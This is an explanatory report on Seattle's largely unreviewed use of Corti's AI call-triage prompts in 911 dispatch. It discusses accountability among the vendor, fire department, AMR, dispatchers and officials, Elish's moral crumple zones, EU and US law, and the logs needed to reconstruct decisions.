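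Corti's publicity described a larger role for the software. Its chief executive wrote that cities like Seattle had integrated AI into emergency dispatch since 2019, with "real-time, data-driven support". The department says live use of the AI began in December 2023, but it used Corti's call-taking software before then, so the two accounts may partly describe different products. A council member who read only the publicity could not have known which calls the AI affected.

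### The missing review

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the city never reviewed Corti's software under it. Because the ordinance covers analysis, it could apply even if the software only analyses calls that 911 centres have long recorded. Jevan Hutson, who directs the University of Washington's technology law clinic, told Beekman that he did not see how the department could escape a review.

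The same department followed the procedure for a much smaller project. In July 2026 it proposed buying up to three drones to give crews an aerial view of fires and rescues. *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (Seattle Fire Department, 2026) announced a draft impact report, four public meetings and a comment period. The department also consulted the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and the city's office for civil rights, and it needs approval from the council and the mayor (Duan, 2026, *Seattle Fire Department wants to start using drones. Here’s why*). The department estimated that it would have used the drones 2,589 times in 2025, when it received 197,926 calls.

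The city has assessed one Corti product, but not the prompts. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, dated 31 August 2026, covers a pilot of an app that transcribes conversations between crews and patients at the scene. Crews correct the transcript, a language model extracts the medical details, and crews check those before copying them into the patient's record. Crews must tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. The department had not told callers during more than two years of using software that influences who gets an ambulance.

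### The September hearing and the position since

Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, questioned fire officials about the system in September 2026. He wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order. Scoggins replied that tracking was up to AMR, because these callers were "now out of our system". Kettle pointed out that a resident who dials 911 may not see the distinction, since AMR works for the city.

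Seattle could have demanded tracking or time limits when AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, three years after Hogan's wait. To add them before the contract ends, the city would need the company's agreement. Scoggins said the department had not asked for this but could. Some other cities already have such terms for their nurse lines.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the software, but gave no details. After the 2019 memo became public in November, experts called on the department to suspend the live prompts until a public evaluation was complete. The most recent account, NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, is an AI-assisted summary that deserves some caution. It reports that the mayor's office has promised an early 2027 update on all of the city's AI uses, and that the university's evaluation has no published results or timetable.

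### Separating the duties

Suppose a caller in Seattle has a headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The software prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to the nurse line, and the dispatcher agrees. A nurse later orders an ambulance, which takes five hours to arrive. Each person and organisation involved could have prevented a different part of this.

As the vendor, Corti is responsible for how the software handles the caller's words. It should know how often its model misses dangerous symptoms, whether the model misses more of them when callers have strong accents, and what changes with each update. It should tell its customers all of this, and its advertising should match the evidence. Seattle, not Corti, decides whether to show dispatchers a prompt during a live call.

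The fire department decides how dispatchers use the software's prompts, so it has to test the prompts on its own calls first, train dispatchers in what a prompt means and find out what happens to the people they divert. The city also has to keep the local facts in its dispatch systems correct, whether or not the software is AI. In November 2021, William Yurek died of a heart attack in Seattle after his 13-year-old son called 911. Medics had waited outside for a police escort because his address was on a list of places flagged as dangerous. Beekman (2022), in *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*, reports a former manager's claim that he raised concerns about such warnings before Yurek's death and that the city punished him for it. The manager blamed the death on an inaccurate, outdated list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Faulty Seattle dispatch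 system blamed in death of father*. If these allegations are right, a wrong entry in a knowledge base delayed the medics, and no AI model was involved.

In the headache example, AMR has a duty to assess the patient and a duty to reach them. Its nurse talks to the patient after the dispatcher does, so the nurse has a second chance to recognise the danger. The contract allowed Hogan's 10-hour wait, but that doesn't settle whether such a wait is acceptable care. The city shares responsibility for a delay that its contract permits.

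The dispatcher is responsible for what happened on the call. If the caller mentioned the stiff neck and the protocol required an ambulance for it, the dispatcher should have rejected the prompt. If the caller never mentioned it and the protocol allowed the transfer, the dispatcher did nothing wrong. The dispatcher could not have shortened the five-hour wait in either case, because nothing in the dispatch room controls it.

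Elected officials decide which systems need a review and can stop a project until it has had one. Mayor Katie Wilson paused an expansion of the police camera network until New York University's Policing Project had audited it, then let the expansion go ahead in November 2026. South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026) reports that the audit produced 19 recommendations and cost about $233,000, a little less than the city pays Corti in a year. The prompts predate Wilson, who took office in January 2026, but she and the council have known about them since at least June.

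Officials also rely on staff to enforce the rules they pass. The Urbanist reports that Seattle's chief technology officer is responsible for enforcing the city's AI policy. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) explains that the officer must also report to the council every year on whether the surveillance ordinance is meeting its goals. The prompts were in use through two of these annual deadlines before the public heard of them. A yearly report can't reveal a system that nobody has submitted for review, so the city also needs a complete list of the software its departments use.

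### Elish's argument about the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to it, even if that operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish says an operator can absorb blame in a similar way, but this harms the operator and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

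Elish starts by observing that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while the public and the courts still look for one person who was in charge. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but the control room's indicator light showed only that it had received the signal to close. She also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand, which the automation had given them little chance to practise. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but Elish objects to accounts that leave out the design and training that made those mistakes likely.

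Seattle fits part of this description. The fire chief, the assistant chief and Corti all answered criticism by pointing out that the dispatcher decides, which would make it easy to blame the dispatcher if a prompt led to a death. Yet dispatchers didn't choose the software, write AMR's contract or exempt the nurse line from time limits. They also can't learn from the results of diverted calls, because the department doesn't follow up on them.

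But Seattle's dispatchers have more control than the crews in Elish's examples. The pilots had to take over a failing flight within seconds, while a dispatcher can ignore a prompt without penalty. Dispatchers have less freedom in practice if automation bias leads them to trust the prompt or they are too busy to question it, but they are still partly responsible for a plainly wrong transfer.

Nobody has publicly blamed a dispatcher either. Reporters and council members directed their questions at the department, and Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR. The absence of blame is only weak evidence against Elish's argument, which is about what happens after a failure, because nobody has yet traced a failure to the prompts. The department's lack of tracking makes it less likely that anyone will. A patient could die after a bad prompt without anyone identifying the prompt as a possible cause, and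 then no one would be blamed for it.

The OECD entry shows that people can also mistakenly blame the software. Those who blame AI for Hogan's death may never ask why the city exempted her ambulance from any time limit. Elish's argument is a good reason for investigators to look beyond the person most directly involved, but they should also look beyond the software.

### What European law requires

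The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out duties for vendors and users of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. In Europe, software like Seattle's would fall under this list because it classifies emergency calls.

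A vendor can avoid the high-risk rules if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence decisions. The vendor has to document its reasons before selling the system. Software that corrects the spelling of street names might qualify. Software advertised as greatly increasing the number of diverted calls would be hard to exempt, because that claim implies that its prompts influence decisions.

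It is harder to tell whether the Act covers older dispatch software. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but includes knowledge-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A list that assigns two fire engines to every house fire probably falls outside the Act. The four flood rules might or might not be covered, because people wrote them but the software chains them together to reach new conclusions.

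Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. Article 26 covers the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. A dispatch centre would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
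- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the vendor if it may pose a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms their health, safety or rights.

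If these rules applied in Seattle, the freedom to ignore prompts would count in the department's favour, but its failure to inform callers or track the diverted calls would not. However, the Act protects people in the EU, so a Danish vendor may have to meet stricter conditions in Copenhagen than in Seattle.

For now, the duties don't bind European centres either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses. Under the Act as adopted, a system already in service before the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A centre that installs a tool next year could use it for some time before the duties apply.

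The AI Act mostly sets duties and penalties and does not decide who compensates an injured caller. The EU's new product liability directive helps settle that question for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence. If a court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it does not, the court can presume the product was defective.

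### What American law requires

In the United States, a caller's chance of compensation depends mainly on the state. Many states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence, but not of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Federal law (47 U.S.C. § 615a) gives centres, their employees and their vendors at least as much protection on mobile and internet calls as on landline calls. If a state's protection covers vendors, a company that sells dispatch software might try to rely on it.

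Many states also follow the public duty doctrine, which holds that a government's duty to protect everyone doesn't by itself let one person sue. Washington's Supreme Court limited this defence in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023). A woman called 911 when her husband had a heart attack, but the crew went to a nearby nursing home instead of the couple's address. The court held that the city owed the couple an ordinary duty of reasonable care once it had undertaken to respond to their call. It did not decide whether the city had broken that duty.

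The ruling should make it harder for Seattle to avoid a claim over a badly handled medical call. It doesn't settle whether the city is liable after a dispatcher transfers the caller to a private nurse line. The city might argue that its response ended with the transfer, much as Scoggins told the council that these calls had left its system. The caller could answer that the transfer was the city's response. The caller would also have to show that the delay affected the outcome, which is hard if nobody recorded when the ambulance came.

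The main federal rules on high-impact AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and AI used for safety-critical functions in emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't meet these requirements unless they get a waiver.

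These rules bind only federal agencies, so Seattle's fire department is free to ignore them, although a city could copy them into its own contracts. Even if the rules applied, a department could argue that a prompt is not the "principal basis" for a decision because the dispatcher also considers other things. A critic could respond by pointing to how often dispatchers accept the prompts. Settling this would require a record of what dispatchers did after each prompt.

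State AI laws are mostly general and don't name 911 centres. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This would probably cover an assistant that answers a city's non-emergency line. It is less clear that it would cover software like Corti's, which only listens while the caller talks to a human dispatcher. A disclosure rule that depends on interaction can therefore miss AI that callers are unlikely to notice on their own.

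### Records for reconstructing a decision

All of these rules are hard to enforce if nobody can establish what happened on a call. An override log would contain some of the evidence, but an investigator looking into the call about the headache would need all five of these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The audio, the transcript and the dispatcher's entries, with times | Whether the caller mentioned the stiff neck and the software misheard it |
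| System version | The model, rules, local data and alert threshold in use that day | Whether an update or a new setting caused the error |
| Advice shown | The exact message and when it appeared on the screen | Whether the dispatcher saw the prompt before deciding |
| Human action | The dispatcher's questions, choice and reason, with times | Whether the dispatcher followed the prompt or had already decided |
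| Outcome | The nurse's findings, the ambulance's arrival and the hospital's diagnosis | Whether the transfer delayed treatment that the patient needed |

The centre's record of each call should include the system version, which is easy to overlook. If a vendor updates its model every month, running an old call through today's model may give different advice. A language model's answer can vary even without an update, so the centre has to store the original message instead of trying to recreate it. The centre should also record calls on which the software gave no advice, because otherwise nobody can study the emergencies the software failed to flag.

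The records needed to investigate a wrong recommendation belong to different organisations. In Seattle, the fire department has the call, Corti runs the model, AMR tracks the nurse-ordered ambulance, and a hospital makes the final diagnosis. The records need a shared incident number, and the contracts have to give the city access to its contractors' records. Otherwise, a city that wants to investigate has to ask for evidence from companies that may be liable.

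Centres also have to keep records long enough for them to be used in a lawsuit. The lawsuit over Hogan's death ended about four years after her call. A centre that kept its logs for only the AI Act's minimum of six months would have deleted them years before the case ended. Keeping every recording for a decade would raise privacy concerns, because callers share very private medical information. A centre could delete routine recordings sooner, keep the technical log for longer, and preserve everything as soon as someone complains or a patient dies unexpectedly.

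The assessment of the crews' note-taking app shows how unclear such rules can be. It says the fire department will keep no data after the crew has transferred the notes into the patient's record, but the next sentence says the original transcript and handwritten notes are stored according to city requirements. Automatic deletion protects patients' privacy, but if a transcription error reached the medical record, an investigator would need the transcript to trace it.

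In the flooded county, the records could support any of three explanations for why both nearby boats went to the mill. If the log shows that Boat 1's position was 20 minutes old, the investigator should ask who knew that the radio mast had failed and why the software still used the position. If the stored rules show that someone had deleted a rule about care homes the week before, the investigator should question the person who approved the change. If the care home's call was at the top of the screen and the dispatcher accepted the recommended boats after two seconds, the investigator should ask the dispatcher why, and then the county how many other calls that dispatcher was handling.
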